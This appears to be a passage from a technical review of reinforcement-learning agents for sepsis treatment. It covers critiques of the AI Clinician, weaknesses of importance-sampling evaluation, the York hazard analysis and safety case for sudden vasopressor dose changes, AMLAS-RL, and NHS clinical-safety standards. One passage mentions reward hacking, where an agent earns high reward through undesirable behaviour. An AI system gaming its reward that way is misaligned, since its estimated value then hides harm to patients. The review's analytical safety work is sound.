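The average value reported by the AI Clinician's designers gives little idea of what the agent would advise for one patient. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) looked at individual cases because one result in the original paper puzzled them. In most of the designers' 500 models, a policy of giving nobody any drugs had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy. Jeter and colleagues asked for the code in October 2018, and when it did not arrive they rebuilt the agent from its published description.

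Their version learned from 5,366 patients in the same Boston database who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, and it made a decision every hour instead of every four hours. These patients were sicker than the original group, and 40% died. The doctors' policy scored roughly 15 to 20 and the best agent about 40, which corresponds to about 30% mortality. But in the one patient chart they published, mean arterial pressure was below the recommended 65 mm Hg for much of the time between hours 20 and 35, and the agent recommended no treatment. They also feared that the agent might recommend vasopressors for patients with normal blood pressure, but they presented no such case.

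### Reward, data or evaluation

Jeter and colleagues partly blamed the reward. The agent was rewarded only for survival at 90 days, not for restoring blood pressure, and they argued that this kept it from learning how fluids and vasopressors affect blood pressure. That is plausible, but they did not report training a second agent with a blood-pressure reward to see whether the error went away.

They also blamed the four-hour windows. Within one window, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can start a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The summary may then show a normal pressure and a vasopressor dose, and an agent could learn that patients with normal pressure benefit from the drug. This could explain unnecessary vasopressors, but not the untreated patient in the chart, because the rebuilt agent used one-hour windows. Their objection to the 750 patient states applies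 to both agents. A state describes the patient at one moment, so a patient who is rapidly getting worse can be in the same state as a stable one.

Jeter and colleagues criticised the evaluation's use of importance sampling, the weighting method behind the value estimates. This method does not penalise the agent for its choices in cases where the doctors disagreed with it. They wrote that the agent therefore learns to avoid treating very sick patients, which seems to confuse training with evaluation. The AI Clinician learned its policies from a model of how patients move between states, and its designers applied the weights afterwards, to score the finished policies and choose one. The weights could still have led them to choose a policy that avoids hard cases.

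### The designers' reply

Komorowski, Celi and other designers of the AI Clinician replied within weeks in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They objected that Jeter and colleagues had tested a different model on a small part of the data. The test also included only patients who received both drugs, which excluded one of the hardest decisions, whether to start a drug at all. The designers called the published chart cherry-picked. The patient's doctors had accepted a blood pressure of 50 mm Hg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, so they probably had a reason that the data did not show. This is a good answer to the claim that the chart reveals a fault in the AI Clinician, but it does not show what the AI Clinician would have advised for the same patient.

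Komorowski and colleagues defended the 90-day reward with the same arguments against short-term targets that Komorowski made in his thesis. They added that doctors themselves often give too much fluid to improve blood pressure and urine output, which harms the organs later. These are strong reasons not to reward blood pressure alone, but with a 90-day reward it is still hard to tell which treatment helped a patient survive.

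They also disagreed that a vasopressor is always wrong for a patient with normal pressure. Most patients for whom the agent recommended one would have received less than 0.22 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and a recent randomised trial had found that early norepinephrine improved control of shock. They accepted that four hours was coarse but called it a compromise with the available data. They also accepted that the agent might have learned some wrong decisions, and said this was why it was not ready for clinical use.

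The designers attributed the no-drug policy's high value to the healthy, untreated patients who remain in that calculation. They argued that their agent could not have gained in the same way, because it recommended vasopressors more often than doctors did. This only partly answers the objection, because an agent can recommend more drugs overall and still agree with the doctors mostly on the easier patients, and its score is based on the patients on whom they agree.

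The designers also wrote in their reply that they considered the agent's advice well supported, because doctors had chosen its preferred treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. They had also simulated 2.5 million patient stays with their model of the doctors' policy. The simulation predicted mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the records, and an average stay of 14.51 windows, against 14.42.

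### A second look with the designers' code

Researchers at MIT and Harvard rebuilt the agent using the designers' code and data from 20,090 admissions, then compared its recommendations with the patients' medical notes. *Trajectory Inspection* describes two of these patients in detail.

The first patient was a woman recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Doctors had stopped or greatly reduced her fluids and vasopressors, and later gave her drugs to remove excess fluid. The agent recommended 848 millilitres of fluid and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute, which could have caused fluid to build up in her lungs. For patients in her state, the doctors' most common choice was about 30 millilitres of fluid, enough to keep the drip open, and no vasopressor.

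In the training data, 148 of the 161 patients given that common choice survived (92%), as did all six given the agent's choice. The agent therefore estimated that its choice was better, but even if its true survival rate were also 92%, six patients in a row would survive about 60% of the time. The designers' hard limit on rare treatments removed only those given fewer than five times in a state, so it did not exclude this one.

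In the 100 states where doctors had least often chosen the agent's preferred treatment, the agent's recommendation was based on an average of 6.4 cases, compared with 154.5 for the treatment doctors chose most often. Doctors usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of these states. The agent recommended a vasopressor in 87 states, and a large dose in 49 of those. The 100 states made up 26% of the training data, so the designers' 5% figure was accurate but concealed many poorly supported recommendations.

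The average length of the simulated stays was right, but the distribution of lengths was not. To prepare the data, the designers cut each record off after 20 windows and attached the 90-day outcome there, as if the stay had ended. Their model does not account for how long a patient has been in intensive care, so it spreads these artificial endings over earlier windows and predicts that many patients will leave too soon. Doctors normally wean patients off vasopressors and watch them before they leave, but in 52.8% of simulated stays that ended in survival, the patient was still on a vasopressor at the end, compared with 4.9% in the training records.

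The second patient had lung cancer and pneumonia. He died after he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care, but he survived in all five simulations of the agent's treatment with limited fluids and vasopressors. The agent's inputs did not include his cancer diagnosis. Its objective was 90-day survival throughout, but the researchers note that his doctors may already have been aiming for comfort while he was in intensive care.

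### Changing one design choice at a time

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020), Lu, Shahn and colleagues at MIT, IBM and Harvard tested how much an agent's recommendations depend on its designers' choices. They used a dueling double deep Q-network, a version of the network in Raghu and colleagues' agent. It estimates separately how well the patient is doing and how much each treatment adds. The data came from 7,956 sepsis patients in the Boston database.

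Their baseline agent made hourly decisions, and its input included the total fluid and vasopressor each patient had already received. Like Peng and colleagues' agent, it earned a reward when the predicted risk of death fell. An LSTM, a type of neural network for data recorded over time, compressed each patient's history into the state. They varied the treatment history, the length of the window, the reward, the type of network that compressed the history, and the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights. They trained each version five times. Nobody knows the correct doses, so they compared how often each agent recommended each dose level.

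An appendix to the first version of the paper by Lu and colleagues gives these results, in which GRU is an alternative to the LSTM that they had no clinical reason to prefer or avoid:

| Policy | No vasopressor | Two highest vasopressor levels | Average estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, one-hour windows | 84% | 7% | – |
| Baseline agent (LSTM) | 40% | 23% | 2.9 |
| GRU | 23% | 25% | 3.6 |
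| LSTM, no treatment history | 0% | 86% | 3.7 |
| GRU, no treatment history | 1% | 61% | 9.8 |
| Doctors, four-hour windows | 74% | 13% | – |
| LSTM, four-hour windows | 29% | 32% | 2.6 |

Removing the treatment history had the largest effect. The LSTM agent then recommended a vasopressor essentially every hour, which Lu and colleagues call "an obviously harmful strategy". Their suggested explanation is that doctors limit further treatment when a patient has already had a lot, and that such patients also do worse. An agent without data on past doses may therefore attribute the better outcomes of patients who had received less treatment to the further treatment they were given. The earlier deep Q-network agents for sepsis had also left treatment history out of the state.

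Longer windows also led to more vasopressors, partly because a four-hour window is more likely than a one-hour window to include a dose. The doctors' figures rose as well.

For the reward, they replaced the fall in predicted risk with a long-term score. If H is the number of hours the patient survived after admission, Y the SOFA score at the end of the stay, M the worst possible SOFA score and C a constant, the first version of the paper gives the score as:

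$$U = \begin{cases} \log\left(1 + \dfrac{M - Y}{C}\right) & \text{if } H \ge 8760 \text{ (one year)} \\[2ex] \log\left(1 + \dfrac{H}{8760}\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agents trained on this score recommended high fluid doses more often than the baseline for every value of C that Lu and colleagues tried. With C = 100, the agent recommended the maximum fluid dose 40% of the time. The results also varied more between seeds. However, Lu and colleagues trained these agents for 15,000 steps instead of 100,000, so the reward was not the only difference.

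The formula has a flaw that they do not mention. With M = 24 and C = 100, a patient who survives the year with no organ failure scores log(1.24), about the same as a patient who dies after 88 days. Anyone who dies later in the year scores higher than every survivor. This may be a misprint, because the paper describes survival time as all that matters when C is large. If they trained the agent on the formula as printed, it received higher rewards for some deaths than for survival.

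Even the random seed affected the recommendations. Baseline agents that differed only in their seed recommended no vasopressor in 27% to 48% of hours and the top dose in 8% to 23%. Their estimated values were similar, so the estimates gave no basis for choosing between the agents. The agents also recommended aggressive treatment for the wrong patients. For patients with SOFA scores below 5, they were five to seven times as likely as doctors to choose vasopressors, while for the sickest patients they rarely recommended the maximum doses that doctors commonly used.

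### Guidance on rewards and inspection

Some of the AI Clinician's designers had already helped to write general advice on these problems. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) warn that an agent rewarded only for reaching blood pressure targets may give too much vasopressor and cause long-term harm. This supports the designers' case against a simple blood-pressure reward. Gottesman and colleagues do not rule out short-term goals, but they ask for clinicians' input on the reward and note that errors in the data can corrupt it. They also advise checking whether a policy will behave as intended, even if its evaluation appears perfect.

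Gottesman and colleagues give more specific advice in their longer 2018 paper. They say researchers should identify the inputs that most affect a recommendation, change them, and check that the recommendation changes as a doctor would expect. Researchers should also look at what distinguishes the cases where the agent and the doctors disagree. The paper also recommends that clinicians review the reward and the patient states before training and the policy afterward, and that they judge whether meeting a short-term goal is likely to improve survival.

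### How a few matching patients can hide a dangerous policy

A small example shows why a high estimated value is weak evidence of safety. Suppose 1,000 patients each stay for three windows and 800 survive. With +100 for survival, −100 for death and no discounting, the doctors' policy is worth 60. A new agent recommends one treatment per window, and each time there is a 20% chance that the doctor gave the same one. On average, 1,000 × 0.2³ = 8 patients match the agent's advice throughout. Each of them gets a weight of 1/0.2³ = 125, and the other 992 get zero. If exactly eight match and all of them survive, the estimate is:

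$$\hat V = \frac{1}{1000}\,(8 \times 125 \times 100) = 100$$

The agent appears to save everyone. If one of the eight patients dies, the estimate drops to 75, and if two die, it drops to 50, which is below the doctors' score. Even if the agent is no better than the doctors, all eight survive with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

Komorowski and colleagues, who designed the AI Clinician, measured uncertainty by resampling their records many times. Resampling would not expose the problem in this example, because a resample drawn from eight survivors contains only survivors. Their version of the estimator divides by the total weight, so nearly every resample would again give 100. They acknowledged that their confidence intervals might be biased.

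Suppose the agent would move 100 of the 1,000 patients from no vasopressor straight to the top dose, and no doctor did this. All 100 have a weight of zero, so the estimate is the same whether the jump would be harmless or would kill them all. The method is valid only if doctors sometimes give each treatment the agent recommends, and for these patients they never did.

Estimators that fill such gaps with a model's predictions can be just as misleading. Lu and colleagues estimated by far the highest value, 9.8, for the GRU agent with no treatment history, although it recommended the maximum vasopressor dose 60% of the time. The agent's rewards sum to the total fall in a patient's log-odds of death, so without discounting, a value of 9.8 would mean cutting the risk of death from 50% to about 1 in 18,000. The problem of few matching patients has also persisted. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment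 Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) gives the concentration of weight on a few patients as one reason for not training its language model directly on patient outcomes.

The AI Clinician's designers had also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the agent's advice. They later pointed out that this comparison averages the difference in dose over each patient's stay, so a patient who receives a litre more fluid than advised and later a litre less counts as a perfect match. Gottesman and colleagues had found a more basic problem in 2018, when they plotted mortality against the difference in dose for their own agent, a policy of random doses and a policy of no treatment. Mortality was lowest near a perfect match for all three, largely because sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often.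 For vasopressors, they could not tell the three graphs apart.

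## Tracing a dangerous dose change to design choices, 2020–2021

Safety engineers at the University of York began with the ways vasopressor treatment can harm a patient, then asked what in the hospital or in the agent's design could cause each harm. The early critics of sepsis agents had instead started from puzzling results and looked for explanations.

In February 2020, Habli, Lawton and Porter warned in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that the AI Clinician could go against usual practice by recommending a sudden change in vasopressor dose, because it ignores a patient's earlier states when it makes a decision. Habli, a computer scientist at York, and Lawton, a doctor at Bradford Royal Infirmary, then worked with Yan Jia on a sepsis agent adapted from that of Raghu and colleagues.

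### The workflow and the guidewords

Jia and colleagues first charted sepsis care with the agent included. The doctor chooses doses of fluid and vasopressor, sees the agent's recommendation, and then makes a final decision, after which a nurse gives the drugs. Most advisory systems show their recommendation first. The team wanted the doctor to choose a dose first so that a later trial could measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice without checking it. If a doctor changes a correct first dose to a wrong one after seeing the advice, the agent has made the decision worse.

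The team then applied a method called SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). It descends from a technique that chemical engineers use to study flows through a plant, but it follows flows of information. For each flow, the analysts ask what would happen if it went wrong in one of five ways, each with its own guideword:

- omission: something intended does not happen
- commission: something unintended happens
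- early
- late
- incorrect

Two safety engineers, one intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers carried out the analysis. They applied the guidewords to the last step, giving the vasopressor, and found six hazards. The patient might get no vasopressor, an unnecessary one, the wrong one, the wrong dose, a sudden change of dose, or the drug too late. They dropped the guideword "early" because researchers were still studying whether doctors should start vasopressors sooner, so the team could not call an early dose a mistake. Dropping it is reasonable for patients in general, but a dose can still come too early for a particular patient.

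The team worked backwards through the chart from each hazard. A step can go wrong internally, as when a busy nurse forgets to give the drug, or because of a faulty input from the previous step, such as a missing decision from the doctor. That missing decision is then a fault in the doctor's step, with its own causes. Jia's doctoral thesis, *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (2021), gives the full tables for five steps: the nurse's administration of the drug, the doctor's decision, the agent's recommendation, the agent's data processing, and data entry.

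### Nineteen causes of a sudden dose change

The published analysis lists 19 possible causes of a sudden change in vasopressor dose:

| Step | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Giving the drug | 1. Kinked line; 2. pump failure; 3. line not connected to the patient; 4. no drug added to the fluid in the syringe or bag; 5. nurse prepares the wrong dose; 6. nurse adjusts the dose inappropriately |
| Final decision | 7. Doctor does not check the current dose; 8. doctor's own first recommendation has a sharp change; 9. doctor accepts a sharp change recommended by the agent |
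| Design of the agent | 10. Insufficient state features; 11. coarse reward function; 12. inappropriate "cost function"; 13. hyperparameters not optimised; 14. inappropriate training data |
| Patient data | 15. Corrupted data; 16. another patient's data entered; 17. wrong values entered, for example in the wrong unit; 18. another patient's test results received; 19. incorrect test results received |

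Jia's thesis treats a sudden drop and a sudden rise as separate hazards, with 21 causes in total. The shorter list merges two pairs of causes that differ only in direction. This makes it easier to read but hides that the thesis lists causes 1 to 4, which interrupt the drug, only for a drop.

The 19 causes are also not all independent. A bad design choice affects the patient only if the doctor accepts the resulting advice, so causes 10 to 14 act through cause 9. The team rated the hazard "major/considerable" on the health service's five-step severity scale, which runs from minor to catastrophic. They did not analyse cause 8 further because they were studying the agent's recommendation, not the doctor's.

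### How each design choice could produce the jump

Jia and colleagues name each of the five design-time causes in a few words. Simple examples show how each cause could lead an agent to recommend raising the vasopressor dose from zero to 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

Suppose two patients have the same blood pressure, lactate and total SOFA score, but one is on no vasopressor and the other is on a dose of 0.27. If the state features leave out the current dose, the agent receives the same input for both patients and must recommend the same dose. A recommendation of 0.786 would then be a large increase for the patient on 0.27 and a jump from zero for the other. The York agent's 47 features included "fluids and vasopressors received", so it probably had some information about the current dose. It had no feature for the change since the previous window. Such a feature would let an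 agent distinguish a jump from a gradual increase, but would not by itself make it prefer the gradual increase.

Suppose a patient with low blood pressure is on no vasopressor. A dose of 0.135 would lower lactate by 0.3 over the next four hours, and a dose of 0.786 would lower it by 0.5. The original SOFA score gives both doses the same number of points, so their rewards differ only in the lactate term of Raghu and colleagues' reward formula, which the York agent also used for its intermediate rewards. That term is 2 × tanh(0.3), or 0.58, for the moderate dose and 2 × tanh(0.5), or 0.92, for the top dose. The agent therefore receives 0.34 more for going straight to the top dose, even if the patient's blood pressure rose dangerously in the first hour and then settled.

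Suppose the trained network estimates the value of the moderate dose at 9.0 and that of the top dose at 9.1. If both estimates match their targets exactly, the standard training loss (the team's "cost function") is zero. Raghu and colleagues' penalty, which applies only to values beyond ±20, is also zero. The agent recommends the top dose because its estimated value is 0.1 higher, whatever the patient was receiving before. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) criticised the earlier loss for taking no account of how fast the dose changed.

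*Hyperparameters* are settings that designers choose before fitting the network, such as the size of each adjustment to its weights. Suppose no vasopressor and the top dose are equally good for a stable patient, but poor settings leave errors of up to 0.5 in the network's estimates. A small change in the patient's readings can then change which estimate is higher, so the advice switches back and forth between no vasopressor and the top dose. Designers may not notice this if they choose settings only by how well the estimates fit held-out records.

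A misplaced decimal point in the training data can turn a dose of 0.05 into 0.5, which belongs to the top dose level. If the patient did well on the low dose they actually received, the agent learns that the highest level works.

### From causes to requirements

The team turned the causes into requirements for the agent. R0, the overall aim, is that sudden changes in the recommended dose must be "close to clinician practice". R1 to R5 each address one design-time cause. The last column lists what the team counted as meeting each requirement in their first version of the agent.

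| Cause | Requirement | First version |
|---|---|---|
| 10. State features | R1: enough features to allow control of sudden dose changes | 47 features of the patient and treatment |
| 11. Reward function | R2: an appropriate reward that allows recognition of the desired clinical outcome | +15 or −15 for survival or death at 90 days, plus SOFA and lactate terms |
| 12. "Cost function" | R3: an appropriate function that penalises hazardous behaviour | Standard loss, plus a penalty on values beyond ±20 |
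| 13. Hyperparameters | R4: settings optimised on validation data | Manual tuning on a validation set |
| 14. Training data | R5: patients chosen by recognised criteria | Patients who met the Sepsis-3 definition, with some exclusions |

This first agent met R1 to R5, but the team recognised that they still had to check R0, and the agent failed it. They took the largest change between consecutive doses for each of 2,160 test patients. It exceeded 0.75 for 756 patients (35%) under the agent's policy, compared with 60 (3%) under the doctors' policy.

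The failure shows that some of the requirements are weak. R3 requires a penalty on hazardous behaviour, but the first loss accepted as meeting it had no term for any hazard. R5 covers only part of the cause it addresses, because a patient can meet the definition of sepsis and still have a misplaced decimal point in the dose record. The team handled such errors separately by correcting outliers.

After the test, the team added a state feature for the change in dose and a second penalty to the loss, keeping the reward function and patient group the same. The agent then made far fewer jumps. This supports the state features and the loss, taken together, as a cause of the jumps, but the result does not show how much each contributed because the team changed both at once. The team did not test the other three possible causes on the list.

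### One threat from the hazard table to the safety case

The SHARD tables list "cost function used for RL model development is not appropriate" as an internal fault in the step where the agent makes its recommendation. This fault can lead the agent to recommend a sharp rise in dose, which the doctor may accept through automation bias. The nurse then receives the order and carries it out. The analysts had reached the fault by tracing this path backwards, and it became cause 12 and led to requirement R3.

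The team then put the causes into bow-tie diagrams. A bow-tie diagram has an unwanted event, called the top event, at the centre. Threats, the causes that contribute to the top event, are on the left, and its consequences are on the right. Barriers are on the lines between them. Each barrier is a group of related controls, which are the specific measures that people take.

The inappropriate loss is one of five threats in the first diagram, whose top event is that the agent recommends a sudden change of dose. This threat has three controls. Two belong to a barrier called "design considerations", and the thesis describes them as the loss with its original penalty and the added penalty on sudden dose changes. The third, in the "evaluation" barrier, is testing the agent on patients whose records it did not learn from. In a second diagram, the agent's recommendation and a kinked infusion line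 are both threats, and the top event is that the patient receives the sudden change. The controls in this diagram include the infusion pump's alarm and the nurse's practice of taking any concern back to the doctor.

The last stage is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Jia and colleagues laid theirs out as a tree of claims. The claim at the top (G0) is that the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis is controlled. The branch for the loss runs as follows:

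1. The risk from vasopressors is controlled (G1).
2. The hazard of a sudden dose change is controlled (G3).
3. The barriers against it are diverse and effective (G5).
4. The requirements for the agent's design are satisfied (G8).
5. The loss is appropriate, as R3 demands (G14).
6. The loss has the specific features that meet this demand (G18).

The evidence under the last claim describes the loss, including the new penalty, and shows that the control exists. Evidence that the control works is on a separate evaluation branch (G7), which compares how often the doctors and the two versions of the agent made large dose changes. R0 gives no figure for "close to clinician practice", and the team accepted 8% of patients as close to the doctors' 3%.

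R0 also compares only how often jumps occur, not which patients they occur in. Doctors may have made their 60 jumps in emergencies. An agent that made the same number in stable patients would meet the requirement but be much more dangerous.

Other barriers in the safety case are weaker than they appear in the diagram. For example, "interpretability" is meant to help the doctor judge the agent's advice, but the evidence for it is a ranking of the features that best predict whether the agent recommends any vasopressor. The team deliberately left out dose size, so the ranking cannot help a doctor distinguish a cautious start at 0.04 from a jump to 0.786.

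The doctor is another barrier against unsafe recommendations. Habli and colleagues had argued that a doctor who works out the best treatment independently gains little from the agent, while one who accepts its advice blindly provides no real check. They also doubted that a safety case written before deployment could cover every clinical situation. For example, an agent may have no data on how much fluid a patient has lost through sweating, because nobody can record it electronically, and it may recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged.

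### How much the analysis depends on the analysts

The strongest argument for the method is that the more dangerous agent scored higher on the usual performance measure. In 2020, Jia and colleagues estimated an average return of 10.9 for the original agent, 8.07 for the safer version and 7.16 for the doctors. Patients whose doses were closest to the original agent's advice also had the lowest mortality, the same kind of result that had made the AI Clinician look effective. None of these figures revealed the dose jumps. The team found them because they had decided beforehand to treat such jumps as a hazard and counted how often they occurred.

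It is less clear that the guidewords led them to this danger. Habli, Lawton and Porter had described it in February 2020, and the 2020 paper had already measured it without mentioning SHARD. The guideword "incorrect" most naturally suggests a single wrong dose. To see that two doses, each acceptable alone, can be dangerous in succession, someone has to know that norepinephrine acts within minutes. Jia acknowledges that clinical knowledge is essential for working out what effects hazards have and which causes are credible.

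The team had one consultant and no nurse, although nurses usually make the adjustments at the bedside. It also had no human factors specialist, though the paper lists one among the experts such work needs. A team led by Festor, with some of the same members, later used expert opinion and published research to define four hazards for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022).

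The full tables omit the five design-time causes from the hazard "no vasopressor administered". The only agent-related causes listed there are failures to produce an answer, such as a software fault or missing data. Yet an agent that is working as built can still recommend no vasopressor for a patient who needs one. Jeter and colleagues had reported such a case in 2019, and a SOFA-based reward can rise when treatment stops. The analysts would presumably class this as a wrong dose, where the design-time causes do appear, but someone who reads only the entry for missing treatment would not think to check the reward.

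The team's measure of the hazard also has gaps. When each level is represented by its median dose, only a move between no vasopressor and the top level exceeds 0.75. A jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746, so it counts as a small to medium change even though the dose rises almost twentyfold. Because the team used only each patient's largest change, a patient with one jump counts the same as a patient with ten.

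Analysts cannot use SHARD to trace a fault inside the network either. In conventional software, they can follow information between blocks that each have a recognisable function. In a neural network, every unit in one layer may connect to every unit in the next, and no single unit has a function that a guideword could usefully describe. Jia concludes that the method can show how a bad recommendation would affect the patient but can hardly explain how the network produced it. This is why the design-time causes are so general that the same five appear, in the same words, under a wrong dose, a sudden drop and a sudden rise.

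"Reward function used for RL model is coarse" is the clearest example. It could mean that the reward comes too rarely, that its terms have the wrong weights, that SOFA is a poor proxy for recovery, or that a term for dose changes is missing. Each fault needs a different repair. "Coarse" also implies that the reward needs more detail, and the control listed in the thesis is a set of intermediate rewards based on SOFA and lactate. But detail caused several faults in Raghu and colleagues' formula, such as the lactate term that rewards a sudden deterioration followed by a slow recovery. A reward for survival alone is coarser and does not have that fault.

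The boundary between causes 11 and 12 is also uncertain. Neither the reward nor the loss penalised a sudden change, and designers could add the penalty to either. The team added it to the loss and then described the loss as the threat. If they had added it to the reward, the same omission would have counted as a coarse reward function. A more useful entry would state which penalty is missing, for example "nothing in the objective penalises a change of more than 0.75 between windows". Engineers could check that statement against the formulas before training.

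### Assurance methods for learned systems

In 2021, researchers at York also published AMLAS, a general method for building safety cases for machine learning. The University of York's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page still offers the method, which has six stages, each with a template argument for the safety case. The stages cover the scope of the safety case, the safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. AMLAS takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given, so a hazard analysis such as SHARD must supply them. Researchers later applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, according to the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician*.

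AMLAS was written for supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL, which covers all five of the York threats in some form. The training plan sets out how the agent perceives its state, and the developers must log their design choices, including the reward function and any cost function. In AMLAS-RL, "cost function" means a penalty for breaking safety rules, either inside the reward or as a separate constraint cost. A team moving between AMLAS and AMLAS-RL could easily mistake it for the training loss.

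Imrie and colleagues treat reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through undesirable behaviour, as a possible sign that the safety requirements were too vague to guide reward design. They also have a separate team write the final tests, and the developers do not see the test plan while building the agent. This could help with a weakness of the York study, where a requirement counted as met until a test showed otherwise.

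Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach its goal in at least 60% of trips, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of trips. In the developers' 1,000 trials, it reached the goal 60.2% of the time, collided in 7.56% of trips, and spent an average of 15.94 steps in unsafe zones, though individual trips may have exceeded 20. The separate team then ran 250 trials that started close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6% and the time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps, so the vehicle failed two of its three requirements. A comparable test for a sepsis agent would use patients who were not on a vasopressor and whose blood pressure had just dropped.

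AMLAS-RL fits clinical agents only partly. It replaces the training dataset with a plan for how the agent will gain experience, usually in a simulator. Sepsis agents learn from a fixed set of hospital records, so the original AMLAS requirements for relevant, accurate, balanced and complete data apply to them more directly. Imrie and colleagues give no clinical example. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, 2025) presents RL-STPA, another hazard analysis adapted to reinforcement learning, and demonstrates it on drone navigation. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) concludes that safety arguments for autonomous AI systems still have gaps compared with those for conventional safety-critical systems.

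### Safety rules for medical software

In England, DCB0129 requires developers of health software to assess its risks, and DCB0160 requires the same of organisations that adopt it. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes this guidance as legally required. The standards cover clinical decision support, so they would apply to a sepsis agent in use. Both require a safety case, and according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, manufacturers must also appoint a clinical safety officer.

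Manufacturers of medical devices also follow ISO 14971, an international standard for risk management. The AI and Digital Regulations Service says developers who have followed it must still meet the English standard DCB0129 where it applies. According to Jia's summary, ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to identify hazards from normal operation, faults and human error. Jia counts an agent's unsafe advice as a fault, although an agent that recommends a dose jump may be doing exactly what its designers trained it to do.

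Under ISO 24971, a companion document, manufacturers should use the hazard analysis in their design and make sure that changes do not create new hazards. The York study used its hazard analysis in its design. However, it examined only one hazard in detail, so it does not show whether the penalty on large dose changes made another hazard more likely, such as a delay in raising the dose for a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing.

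Jia and colleagues objected in 2021 that the English standards assumed conventional software, which people program explicitly. NHS England began reviewing both standards in December 2024, partly because of the clinical risks of AI, as Digital Health reported in *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024). A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, and NHS England promises in *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* to use the responses when it revises the standards.

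Developers who use a ready-made list of AI hazards may still miss the reward function. *Hazards for the Implementation and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Harrison, Despotou and Arvanitis, 2022) collected safety concerns from British guidance, including reward hacking, and condensed them into a table of four hazards with contributing factors. The factors listed for an incorrect clinical decision include poor data, biased training and incorrect use, but not a reward function that favours the wrong treatment.

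## Adding safety penalties to the objective, 2020–2022

In 2020, Jia and colleagues at the University of York added a penalty for sudden dose changes to their agent's training loss. In 2022, a team led by Paul Festor at Imperial College London added penalties for four other kinds of unsafe treatment to the AI Clinician's reward function. Both teams then trained new agents, which made fewer of the penalised recommendations. However, the dose-change penalty may have contributed little to the York agent's improvement, and the AI Clinician made only 6% fewer unsafe choices with the new penalties than without them.

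### The altered training loss

The loss that Jia and colleagues used for their modified agent has three terms:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_{\text{double-target}} - Q(s,a;\theta))^2\big] + \lambda_1 \max\big(|Q(s,a;\theta)| - Q_{\text{thresh}},\, 0\big) + \lambda_2 \max\big(|V_{\text{change}}| - 0.75,\, 0\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss of a double deep Q-network, and the second is Raghu and colleagues' penalty on estimates beyond ±Q_thresh, where Q_thresh is 20. An estimate of 23, for example, adds 3λ₁ to the loss.

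The third term is new. V_change is the vasopressor dose the agent recommends (the one with the highest estimated value) minus the dose in the previous window. A change of up to 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute adds no penalty. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts.

A jump between no vasopressor and the top level's median of 0.786 exceeds the threshold by 0.036, so it adds 0.036λ₂ to the loss. A gap of 4.6 between target and estimate adds 21.16, so λ₂ would have to be almost 600 for the jump to add as much. The York papers do not give the value of λ₂.

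The team also added the relative change in vasopressor dose to the patient's state, describing it as the difference between the current step and the one before. If the "current" dose is the one the doctor was about to give, the feature reveals part of the doctor's decision, and the agent could learn to stay close to it. If the feature instead compares the two most recent doses already given, it adds useful history without revealing that decision.

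### Fewer jumps and fewer vasopressors

Jia and colleagues then repeated their count of large dose changes. The results for the 2,160 test patients, together with figures from the 2020 paper, were:

| Policy | Patients with a change above 0.75 | Share of time on a vasopressor | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 60 (3%) | 15% | 7.16 |
| Original agent | 756 (35%) | 38% | 10.9 |
| Modified agent | 170 (8%) | 24% | 8.07 |

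The number of patients with a jump fell by 77.5%, but it was still nearly three times the doctors' number. The modified agent also recommended vasopressors 37% less often than the original. This may explain some of the improvement, because an agent that uses a drug less often has fewer chances to start or stop it abruptly. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the number of patients with a jump fell by much more than vasopressor use did.

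The modified agent lost about three-quarters of the original agent's estimated advantage over the doctors. Avoiding jumps may have made its treatment less effective, or the original advantage may have been partly an error. The team estimated the advantage using a model that predicts how patients respond to treatment, and the model had little data on jumps because doctors had made very few.

The penalty also uses the same threshold as the test, so an agent that learned to recommend 0.04 for one window and then 0.786 would avoid the penalty and pass the test.

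### What could have caused the improvement

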